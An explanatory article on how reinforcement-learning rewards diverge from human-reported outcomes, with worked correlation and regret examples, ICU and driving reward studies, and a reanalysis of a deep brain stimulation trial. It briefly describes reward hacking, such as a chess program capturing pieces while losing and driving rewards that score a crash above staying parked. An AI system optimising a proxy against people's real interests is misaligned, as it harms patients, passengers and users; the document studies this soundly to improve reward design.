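# Proxy rewards and human-reported outcomes in reinforcement learning

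## What is a proxy reward, and what is a human-reported outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. Researchers use it to make programs that play chess, steer robots, set the strength of medical devices and choose exercises for students. The system acts, receives a number called the reward for what it did, and adjusts itself to get a higher total next time. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward.

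A proxy reward stands in for what people want. Designers use one because they can compute it at every step, which they usually cannot do for what people want. A human-reported outcome is what an affected person says about the result, such as a satisfaction rating, a pain score, or whether they would do it again. Designers train the system on the proxy, but the people it serves judge it by how things turned out for them, and their reports can disagree with the proxy reward.

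### The basic terms

A hypothetical tutoring program leads a student through twenty exercises. Before each one, it uses the student's record so far to choose an easier exercise, a harder one, or a repeat of one the student got wrong. The record is the state, and the choice is the action. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It can involve chance, so formally it gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be "after two mistakes in a row, set an easier exercise nine times in ten."

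The program earns one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. These points are called the environmental reward, even though the designers made them up. The name follows a convention in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which treats anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the rule for awarding points. One run through the twenty exercises is an episode. The log of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

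The rewards of an episode add up to the environmental return. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the student gets the first exercise right, the second wrong and the third right. The program has then collected 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. A correct answer to the twentieth exercise is worth about 0.14, compared with 1 for the first. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 0.83. Few students would say that either figure describes what matters in a course, and choosing γ is only one of many design decisions involved in defining a reward. Setting γ to 1 gives a plain sum, which works as long as every episode ends. The examples below use γ = 1.

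Returns differ from student to student, so the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over very many episodes. Training is a search for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

At the end of the course, the student rates it from 1 to 10. The rating is not used in training. If the program gets better at pleasing students, that is because what earns points also happens to please them.

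Sutton and Barto's chapter states the reward hypothesis, which is that all of what we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. A designer can accept this hypothesis and still choose the wrong number. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when it loses the game. In this example, the reward for captures is the proxy reward, and the reward for winning is the true reward, which would express what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

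*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reward alignment" for when a reward function accurately encodes the preferences of a human stakeholder. The capture-counting program's reward function lacks this property. Anyone can write down the true reward for chess, but nobody can do so for an algebra course. The course's designers have only the points and a rating at the end, which is evidence about the true reward but not the true reward itself.

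### A decision process with two rewards

The textbook model has room for one reward. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, added a second. Their model has these parts:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a starting state s₀, and transition probabilities P, which say how likely each next state is, given the current state and action;
- an environmental reward R(s, a), a known function that the designers can evaluate for any state and action;
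- a human reward distribution Rᴴ(rᴴ | s, a), which is unknown, and from which each step's immediate human reward rᴴ comes;
- a discount factor γ.

This is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state and action settle the odds of what happens next, however the system got there. The state therefore has to carry everything from the past that still matters. (In the tutoring example the points also depend on the student's answer, which only shows up in the next state. The two-reward model survives this small amendment.)

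The two rewards differ in what anyone can see. The designers know R and can compute it after every exercise. Nobody ever observes an immediate human reward. What comes to light is only the discounted total at the end of the episode, the human return:

Gᴴ = rᴴ₀ + γrᴴ₁ + γ²rᴴ₂ + …

When a student gives the course an 8, the model treats the 8 as the sum of twenty hidden contributions, one per exercise. The rating is the same whether each exercise contributed 0.4 or the last one contributed all 8. *HOPE* (2023), an earlier paper on e-learning and healthcare, notes that step-by-step rewards are generally unavailable where people are involved, and that the total alone may be too little information to estimate how well a new policy would do.

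Gao and colleagues model the human reward as random because many underlying factors can affect a person's feedback. Two students may see the same exercises, give the same answers and still rate the course differently because one of them slept badly. The program doesn't record sleep, so the model treats its effect as random. This assumption is convenient but sometimes wrong. If tired students make more mistakes, and the policy assigns easier exercises after mistakes, then easy exercises will be correlated with low ratings even if they don't cause them.

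The model also assumes that a rating is a sum of contributions from each step, and that each contribution depends only on that step's state and action. A student might instead rate the course by its worst moment. The model can represent such a rating if the state records the worst moment so far, but someone has to think of including it. These assumptions make the model compatible with most existing tools for evaluating policies, which are designed for a reward at every step.

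### Four meanings of "human outcome"

At the end of the course, one student rates it a 6. Her test score has risen from 50% to 70%. She was bored for most of the course, but a year later, when she needs the algebra, she is glad she stuck with it. These are four different facts, and each could be called "the outcome for the student".

The 6 is the outcome she reports. Medicine defines such reports strictly because regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), must decide what counts as evidence that a drug helps. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* defines a patient-reported outcome as a measurement that comes directly from the patient, with no interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. By the same standard, a teacher's impression that the student enjoyed herself does not count as the student's report. Reports can be ratings or comparisons. Training language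 models from human feedback mostly relies on comparisons, in which people rank one answer above another. Gao and colleagues use direct ratings, partly because a patient cannot undergo the same surgery several times and rank the experiences.

A test score and a tremor reading from a wristband are both measurements of a person, and such measurements vary in how closely they reflect the person's life. The FDA calls a measurement based on a standardised task, such as a timed walk, a performance outcome. According to its glossary, these tasks require the patient's cooperation and motivation; exams require the same of students. A biomarker, such as the level of a chemical in the blood, is further from the person's life because by definition it does not assess how someone "feels, functions, or survives". When researchers use such a substitute in a trial because they expect it to predict the benefit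 they care about, the FDA calls it a surrogate endpoint, which is the closest medical equivalent of a proxy reward.

Her boredom is what she experienced. According to the glossary, only reports can measure things known only to the patient, such as nausea or the severity of pain. But a report can differ from the experience. She may have been bored through eighteen exercises and still given a respectable mark because the last two went well, or because the teacher was standing behind her.

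Her gladness a year later is closer to what she values on reflection. The FDA has a category for patient preferences, meaning statements of how desirable one alternative is compared with another. But a stated preference is also a report, which a person makes at a particular moment with what she knows then. Whether reports are the right standard for what people value is a separate question.

Published "human returns" often combine people's reports with measurements. In Gao and colleagues' brain-stimulation experiment, the patient's own rating made up half of the human return, and measurements of hand speed and tremor made up the rest. In their tutoring experiment, the human return was the gain in test scores and included no rating. A higher human return therefore doesn't always mean that anyone reported being better off, and readers have to check how each study calculated it.

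### Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and regret

Suppose the designers of the tutoring program have four candidate policies and try each of them on many students. The figures are invented.

| Policy | How it picks exercises | Environmental return (average points out of 20) | Human return (average rating, 1–10) | Rank by points | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At random | 8 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
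| B | Mixes old and new topics | 15 | 8.0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Eases off after each mistake | 16 | 7.5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | Repeats familiar exercises | 17 | 7.0 | 1 | 3 |

Are points a good guide to ratings? The Pearson correlation is a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1, a perfect falling line, to 1, a perfect rising one. With x for points, y for ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is

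r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the four policies this comes to 32 / 34.05, or 0.94. On that figure the points look like an excellent guide.

Nearly all of this correlation is due to policy A. Without A, the remaining three policies lie exactly on a falling line, with the rating dropping half a point for each extra point of reward, and the correlation falls from 0.94 to −1. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, warn about this problem in diabetes research, where cheap blood-based measures stand in for an expensive laboratory procedure. One or two odd measurements can greatly change a Pearson correlation, and a wider range of values generally raises it. They conclude that correlation with the gold standard is not enough to judge a surrogate. The same is true of a proxy reward, because adding one terrible policy to a comparison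 can easily make any sensible reward look good.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so only order counts. For the table it is 0.2. Points and ratings give the same worst and second-best policies, but the other two are swapped. Using ranks also helps when one quantity always rises with the other but not in a straight line. Rudvik and Månsson show simulated data like this, where Spearman is 1 but Pearson is only 0.78.

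Regret measures how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one available. If the designers choose by points, they deploy policy D and get an average rating of 7.0. Policy B would have given them 8.0, so the regret is one rating point. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generalizes this to regret@k, for designers who can try out the k most promising policies before they choose. If they shortlist D and C by points and keep the better-rated one, regret@2 is 0.5. A shortlist of three would include B and reduce the regret to zero.

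So the same reward is nearly perfect by Pearson and close to useless by Spearman, and choosing by it loses one rating point out of eight. For someone who has to pick a single policy, regret matters most, and neither correlation determines it. If students had given policy D a 3.0 instead of a 7.0, the order of the ratings and the Spearman correlation of 0.2 would have stayed the same, but the regret would have risen from one point to five.

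Researchers often report these measures in off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy (the target policy) would perform from trajectories that other policies (the behaviour policies) produced. The estimate takes the place of the points column, and researchers check whether it ranks the target policies correctly. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) reports regret as a plain difference in return, whereas Gao and colleagues divide it by the value of the best policy, which would turn the one point above into 12.5%. That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings were counted from 0 to 9, it would be 14%.

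Pearson correlation has no such dependence. Adding a constant to either quantity leaves it unchanged, because the formula uses only distances from the average, and the average shifts by the same constant. Suppose the program lost a point for each wrong answer instead of gaining one for each right answer. The environmental returns would become −12, −5, −4 and −3 while the ratings stayed positive, but the correlation would still be 0.94. A negative Pearson correlation therefore means that higher values of one quantity tended to go with lower values of the other, not merely that one consists of penalties and the other of positive scores. The constant must be the same for every return, which holds here because every episode has twenty exercises. If students could quit early, subtracting one point per exercise would lower some returns more than others, and the correlation could change.

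## Why do designers train on rewards that leave out what people care about?

Designers often know that their reward is incomplete. Training requires a number at every step, but much of what people care about comes late, is hard to measure or is disputed. All three problems arise in intensive care. Researchers use hospital records to train policies that recommend ventilator settings, or how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

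### How things get left out

A patient can only say whether treatment was worth it once it is over, and some die before then. By that point the policy has made dozens of decisions, and a single number at the end does not show which of them helped. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes how designers usually address this by adding short-term rewards, based on scores of how ill the patient is, to the long-term reward for survival or recovery.

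Some outcomes never enter the records. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies to set ventilators for Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. They wanted to improve quality of life but had too little data about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care as a substitute, alongside mortality and where patients went after hospital. A short stay may mean a quick recovery, but it may also mean that the hospital discharged someone too early, a risk that Zhao (2026) raises about rewards of this kind in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

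Designers also turn matters of degree into pass or fail. A reward for survival treats all survivors alike, although some recover fully and others leave hospital with severe complications. University of Pennsylvania researchers asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to compare various states of health with death, as one of the researchers recounts in CHIBE's *what do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as no better than death, and 67% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live. The tutoring reward that Gao and colleagues studied also has a cut-off, at 80%.

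Some designers also weigh resource use against benefits to people. Gao and colleagues' brain-stimulation reward combines terms for battery use and benefit to the patient in one sum. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, defend this sort of trade-off in principle. If a car's reward gives fuel its correct weight, saving fuel will almost never be worth a collision. But the correct weight is hard to find because fuel, injuries and frightened passengers have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

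Finally, people want different things. In the *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, Covid-19 patients and their families rated the importance of death at 7.5 and respiratory failure at 6.6, whereas health professionals rated both at 9.0. In *Does context matter*, Irish respondents considered 5.3% of health states worse than being dead, compared with 12.2% for British respondents and 15.5% for Australians. All three figures at least doubled when respondents imagined having three months to live with limited support. A designer who sets the reward for survival has to choose among these views or ignore them.

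### Survival or physiology?

The simplest reward in intensive care counts only survival. VentAI, the ventilator system in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, with 90-day mortality as the main measure. Few people would object to this goal, but the reward is sparse because it gives only one number for a whole stay. It is also noisy, because survival depends on how robust or sick the patient is as well as on the quality of care.

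The alternative is to reward short-term physiology, such as a fall in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. This gives feedback at every step, but it is a proxy. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of awarding a point for every blood pressure reading within a target range, which would encourage treatments that merely raise the reading.

Rewards that add physiological measurements to survival give more frequent feedback, but they can track recovery less closely than survival alone. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculated three common rewards for the same sepsis patients and compared the totals with the number of days in the first week that each patient was alive and off organ support. The Spearman correlation was 0.38 for survival alone, 0.30 for a reward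 that added SOFA scores and lactate (a blood chemical that rises in severe illness), and 0.22 for one that added an early-warning score based on vital signs. These figures compare patients under clinicians' care, so they don't show what a policy would do after training on each reward.

Xu and colleagues propose using survival to test a reward and not to train on it. Their system, medR, asks a language model to write candidate rewards. Each candidate has a health score Φ, which is higher when vital signs and laboratory values are near normal, when the measurements are fresh, and early in the stay. The reward for a step is the change in this score minus a charge for the intensity of treatment:

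R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λC(action)

Here C is the intensity and λ is its weight. The researchers use survival afterwards, to evaluate the candidate rewards. They add up each reward over recorded patient stays and check how well the totals correlate with a score that combines whether the patient survived with the share of the stay in which the SOFA score remained close to its level at admission. (Taken literally, their formula gives no credit for a SOFA score that improves a lot.) Two further tests check whether a candidate favours needlessly heavy treatment or decisions based on stale data.

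They then trained policies on different rewards for three tasks and estimated each policy's return from old records. Higher is better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and physiology | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
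| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Training on survival alone did much worse than training on physiology for sepsis, and somewhat worse for ventilation. For kidney support, with only 857 patients, the uncertainty is too large to tell which reward did better. medR's lead over plain physiology in sepsis is also within the margin of error.

The bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues compared all the policies using a reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated. A lower score on that reward doesn't necessarily mean more deaths. The clinicians score lowest in every column, but that may reflect the choice of reward as much as their care. So the argument against training on survival is plausible, but these results don't establish that medR would save more patients. The test also didn't include anything that patients reported themselves.

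In a September 2026 review, Zhao recommends that researchers treat sensitivity to the reward definition as a primary analysis. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, Zhao argues, the researchers have "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Roggeveen and colleagues had already run such a check, varying the weight between short-term physiology and final outcomes from 0.25 to 8. Of 138,240 candidate policies, 17,182 performed well in the first evaluation, but 44% of those proved suboptimal when scored with different weights.

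### Would the reward rather crash?

Driving looks easier because a simulator can supply speed, position and collisions at every step. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail, and devised eight sanity checks for rewards. Four checks look for definite faults: hints that may change which policy is best, trip rankings that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes a policy can learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

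One way to check a reward is to compare its returns for two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | Parked |
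| Intersection with clear views | −10.1 | −1 | Parked |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | Crash |
| City streets (CARLA's original reward) | 501 | 0 | Crash |
| City streets (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | Crash |
| City streets, high-level decisions only | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | Crash |
| City streets, with preset path and speed | 599 | 25 | Crash |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | Crash |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | Crash |

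(For LeTS-Drive, the table gives the return that follows from the reward's formula. Knox and colleagues print −516, but their final result for this reward fits only the larger penalty.)

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return. The racing game is a special case, since nobody gets hurt. In the others, the car collects points for speed or distance until it crashes, and the penalty is too small to cancel them. CARLA, a driving simulator, came with a reward of one point per metre of progress and a penalty of 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

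The remaining two rewards fail a stricter check, which asks how many successful trips make up for one crash. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At the intersection, a successful crossing is worth 0.8, which makes p about 0.83. Under this reward, a car that crashes once for every five successful crossings scores the same as one that never sets off. LeTS-Drive's reward is the strictest of the nine about collisions, but it still scores driving with about one collision per kilometre above not driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US crash about 2,000 times less often.

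One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a driving policy crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Passengers' experience is harder to include in the reward. A reward for progress alone doesn't penalize harsh acceleration and braking. Progress is also hard to define. If the reward rises evenly with distance, a taxi that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues prefer the second. Passenger ratings would capture some of this, but they worry that surveys are biased and too disruptive to run after every ride.

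### Reward design by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and adjust the reward. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people from four US research universities do this. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

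Each participant had an hour to train a simulated creature to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The creature was in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

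Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the goal. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when the two were far apart. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step, instead of making the risky trip to the food. This happens even though the reward seems to rank the four states sensibly.

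Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit, shown by 83% of participants, of judging how good each situation was by itself without thinking about how the points would add up. The study covers one toy task and gave participants only an hour, but they had just four numbers to choose and knew exactly what the goal was. All but one added hints, even though every available algorithm could learn from the goal itself, with one point per step for being fed.

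### When a different reward is sound

A training reward that differs from the goal can still be a good choice if the policies it produces do well on the goal. In an earlier version of the food-and-water task, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found that the best-performing reward penalised hunger less when the creature had drunk. Drinking is a step towards eating, even though the goal gives no credit for it.

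Adding hints to a reward is called reward shaping, and one form of it comes with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if each hint is a change in some score Φ of the situation:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose a car's score is minus its distance from the destination in kilometres, and the discount factor γ is 1. Driving 100 metres closer adds 0.1 points, and driving back subtracts 0.1. A car that goes in circles gains nothing, whereas a plain bonus for forward progress would reward it again on every lap. When the points are summed over a whole trip, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the first. If the designer sets the final score to zero however the trip ends, the total depends only on where the car started, which the policy can't change.

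Many designers add hints without this protection. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving publications. None of the eight they examined in detail separated the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

medR uses the same formula, but the guarantee does not carry over. The theorem preserves the best policy under an original reward, and medR has removed the original reward, survival, from training. Its case therefore rests on how its policies perform when someone tests them against the real goal.

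Designers also have to repeat such a test when the learning method changes. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 different rewards for the food-and-water task and ranked them by how long the creature stayed fed. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking had little correlation with the old one (Kendall's τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 0 means no relation). Researchers can test a new policy in a grid by running it and counting the steps, but in a hospital they would have to try it on patients or estimate from old records how those patients would have fared under it.

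## How closely did rewards follow human outcomes in the brain-stimulation and tutoring studies?

Gao and colleagues tested their policies on patients and, in a separate experiment, on students, and recorded both the environmental return and the human return. Among the patients, policies that earned more reward tended to have worse human returns. Among the students, reward and outcome were almost unrelated. Both results are less reliable than they look, because one bad policy per patient produces most of the negative correlations, and the students' figures measure something different from the patients' figures.

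### The stimulation study

Deep brain stimulation treats the tremor, stiffness and slow movement caused by Parkinson's disease. A generator under the collarbone sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Standard devices send pulses of a fixed strength, which uses up the battery and can cause side effects such as speech problems. An adaptive device changes the strength from moment to moment.

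Four patients came to Duke University each month to test adaptive policies. Every two seconds, a tablet computer read the brain activity near the electrodes, and a policy chose the amplitude (strength) of the next pulses as a percentage of a maximum set by clinicians. For safety, the amplitude could not go below 40% for one patient or 60% for the other three. Each session lasted at least ten minutes, or 300 steps.

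The environmental reward for a step depended on the amplitude a, written as a fraction, and on beta power, the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to be too high in Parkinson's disease:

R = −0.2a, if beta power is below a threshold

R = −1 − 0.2a, if beta power is above it

At 80% amplitude, the penalty per step is 0.16 points when beta power is low and 1.16 points when it is high. The amplitude penalty is meant to save the battery, and it is small. A single step above the beta threshold adds as much penalty as running the device at 100% amplitude instead of 60% for 25 seconds. Gao and colleagues also set a strict threshold for each patient, at the 20th percentile of beta readings from the early sessions.

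Half of the human return came from the patient's rating of the treatment, from 1 to 10, at the end of a session. A quarter came from hand speed, measured by a sensor that timed each grasp as the patient opened and closed one hand as quickly and fully as possible for ten seconds. The remaining quarter came from tremor, measured as the share of the session in which a smartwatch detected at least mild shaking. Gao and colleagues don't say how they put the rating, speed and percentage on one scale.

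*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same programme and explains why the reward contains none of these three measures. Each is taken only once per session, after hundreds of decisions, which is too infrequent for training. The paper also gives the amplitude penalty as 0.3 instead of 0.2, so the programme seems to have used more than one version of the reward. The trained policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than a fixed setting. Most comparisons of hand speed, tremor, ratings and beta power found no significant difference, which Gao, Feng and colleagues take to mean that the policies worked as well as the fixed setting. But they tested the full-size policies for only 80 to 119 minutes per patient, and a test that short could easily miss a real difference.

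Each patient tried six target policies so that rewards could be compared with human outcomes. Five were trained on the reward at different stages of data collection, so that some would be better than others. The sixth, a benchmark for poor control, always stimulated at the lowest permitted amplitude. Clinicians had to judge that a policy gave at least moderate benefit before it qualified for long testing. Each then ran for more than ten sessions, or over 100 minutes, and its human return is the average over those sessions.

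### Is beta power a good marker of symptoms?

Beta power is the strength of electrical activity at about 13 to 35 cycles per second. According to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a 2026 handbook chapter, this activity accompanies slowness and rigidity, and both medication and effective stimulation suppress it as movement improves. Beta power is an attractive reward because it is available every two seconds, responds to treatment, and has a plausible link to the disease.

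The link between beta power and symptoms is weaker than this account suggests. In *Beyond beta rhythms*, Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025) pooled recordings from 119 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 between the severity of movement symptoms and power in the lower part of the beta range, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between patients. Earlier studies had a median of 13 patients and reported 17 significant correlations and 22 non-significant ones. Gerster and colleagues attribute much of this inconsistency to small samples and estimate that a stable result needs more than 100 patients.

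Those correlations compare patients with each other, but an adaptive device has to track changes within one person. Gerster and colleagues therefore also compared the two sides of each patient's brain, since Parkinson's disease usually affects one side more. A broader measure of background electrical activity was higher on the more affected side, but beta power was not.

The timing of beta power may matter as well as its overall level. Beta power normally drops just before a movement. *Reduced pre-movement subthalamic beta desynchronization marks motor deficit in Parkinson’s disease*, published in 2026, found that patients with a smaller drop had worse movement symptoms. The Duke reward only counts how many two-second steps were above a threshold, so it would miss most of this timing information.

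*Coupling between beta band and high frequency oscillations* (2024) notes that stimulation does not reduce beta power in everyone, and that devices controlled by beta power do not suit all patients. All four Duke patients had some tremor, which is not among the symptoms that the handbook chapter links to beta power. In two of them, strong tremor returned within seconds when stimulation was weak. A policy could therefore do well on beta power for these patients without controlling their tremor.

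Even so, devices that respond to beta power seem to help. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main trial, ADAPT-PD, in which people already stable on continuous stimulation switched to an adaptive device at home. Bronte-Stewart, a Stanford neurologist, presented results for two versions, one with a single beta threshold and one with an upper and a lower threshold. Patients gained an average of 1.4 hours a day of "on" time, when their symptoms are under control, with two thresholds and 0.6 hours with one. Individual results varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 hours. Of 45 participants, 44 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

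These comparisons with continuous stimulation were unblinded, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, so patients' expectations may account for part of the gain. The same applies to *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), in which eight patients answered questions about their symptoms at home. The group's overall well-being improved, but only three patients improved significantly as individuals. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that some shorter studies found better control of movement than with continuous stimulation, while others found no difference.

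The trials support using beta power to decide when to turn stimulation up or down. The Duke reward relies on a stronger assumption, that the policy with less time above the threshold is usually better for the patient. At least one result is evidence against this assumption. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2026) reported higher daytime beta power with adaptive stimulation than with continuous stimulation, probably because the adaptive device used a lower amplitude. Yet daily monitoring of symptoms suggested that the adaptive device worked better. The beta term in the Duke reward would probably have given continuous stimulation a higher score.

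Gao and colleagues also compared beta power with each part of the human return, session by session. The correlation with hand speed was low. The correlations with patients' ratings and tremor were low to moderate in three patients and strong in one. The low correlation with hand speed is puzzling because Gao, Feng and colleagues report that hand slowness correlated with beta power in all four participants. The two papers may use different sessions.

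### Four negative correlations

For each patient, Gao and colleagues calculated the correlation between the environmental and human returns of the six policies. The 95% intervals in the table are newly calculated from their figures.

| Patient | Pearson | 95% interval for Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.396 | −0.91 to 0.61 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.477 | −0.93 to 0.55 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.599 | −0.95 to 0.41 | 0.086 |
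| 3 | −0.275 | −0.89 to 0.69 | 0.086 |

On the face of it, this is bad news for the reward. All four Pearson correlations are negative, so higher rewards went with worse outcomes for the patients. But six policies are very few. The usual way to find the interval for a correlation r from n pairs is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back. For patient 2, z is −0.69 and the margin is 1.13, which gives a range from −1.82 to 0.44. Converted back to correlations, that is −0.95 to 0.41. The data are compatible with a reward that is almost perfectly backwards and with one that is moderately good. Averaging the z values of all four patients gives a correlation of −0.44, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.09, which still includes zero. The method also assumes roughly bell-shaped data with no extreme values. These data have extreme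 values, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

Gao and colleagues wrongly attribute the negative correlations to the reward, which "only issues penalties" and so makes every environmental return negative, while the human returns are all positive. Adding a constant to every return leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. If each of patient 2's environmental returns were 200 points higher, they would all be positive, running from about 45 to 121, and the correlation would still be −0.599.

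The same paper contains a counterexample, a simulated task in which a program asks questions about a picture it cannot see. The reward again consists only of penalties, and most outcome scores are positive, but their correlation is +0.606. Gao's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Learning for Control and Decision Making toward Medical Autonomy*, repeats the explanation unchanged.

Penalties could produce a negative correlation indirectly if sessions differed in length. If sessions happened to run longer under the policies that suited patients best, the extra steps alone would lower those policies' environmental returns. Sessions had a minimum length but no fixed length, and Gao and colleagues list the returns without the session lengths, so the comparison may be flawed in this way. They give a different explanation for the correlation.

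### One bad policy per patient

The returns of the individual policies show where the negative correlations come from. These figures are for patient 2, who has the most negative Pearson correlation.

| Policy | Environmental return | Human return | Rank by reward | Rank by human return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −142.20 | 160.42 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | −79.18 | 163.55 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −155.11 | 158.53 | 6 | 5 |
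| 3 | −152.65 | 165.62 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | −154.66 | 161.03 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | −80.63 | 69.42 | 2 | 6 |

Five policies have almost the same human return, between 158 and 166. Policy 5 has less than half that, but ranks second on the reward. The numerator of the Pearson formula, which determines the correlation's sign, is −4,201, and policy 5 contributes −3,602 of it. Without policy 5, the correlation is +0.335.

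For the other three patients, the policy with the worst human return also ranks second of six on the reward. The next table shows the correlation recalculated without that policy. It also shows the regret from choosing by reward, as a percentage of the best human return. Gao and colleagues reported the first column of correlations, and the other figures are new calculations from the published returns.

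| Patient | Pearson, all six policies | Pearson without the worst policy | Loss from the reward's first choice | Loss from its second choice | Average loss from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.396 | +0.238 | 2.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |
| 1 | −0.477 | −0.525 | 4.6% | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| 2 | −0.599 | +0.335 | 1.2% | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| 3 | −0.275 | +0.767 | 0% | 57.3% | 16.2% |

Three of the four correlations become positive, but that doesn't make the reward a good one. With five policies, the correlations are even more uncertain, and the interval for +0.767 runs from −0.36 to 0.98. The remaining policies' human returns are also so close that their order may be due to chance. For patient 1, the best of the five is only 5% above the worst, and Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for these returns. There is also no reason to ignore the worst policy when judging the reward,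 since a reward should help identify bad policies. The recalculation shows only that the negative correlations are not evidence that reward and outcome generally move in opposite directions.

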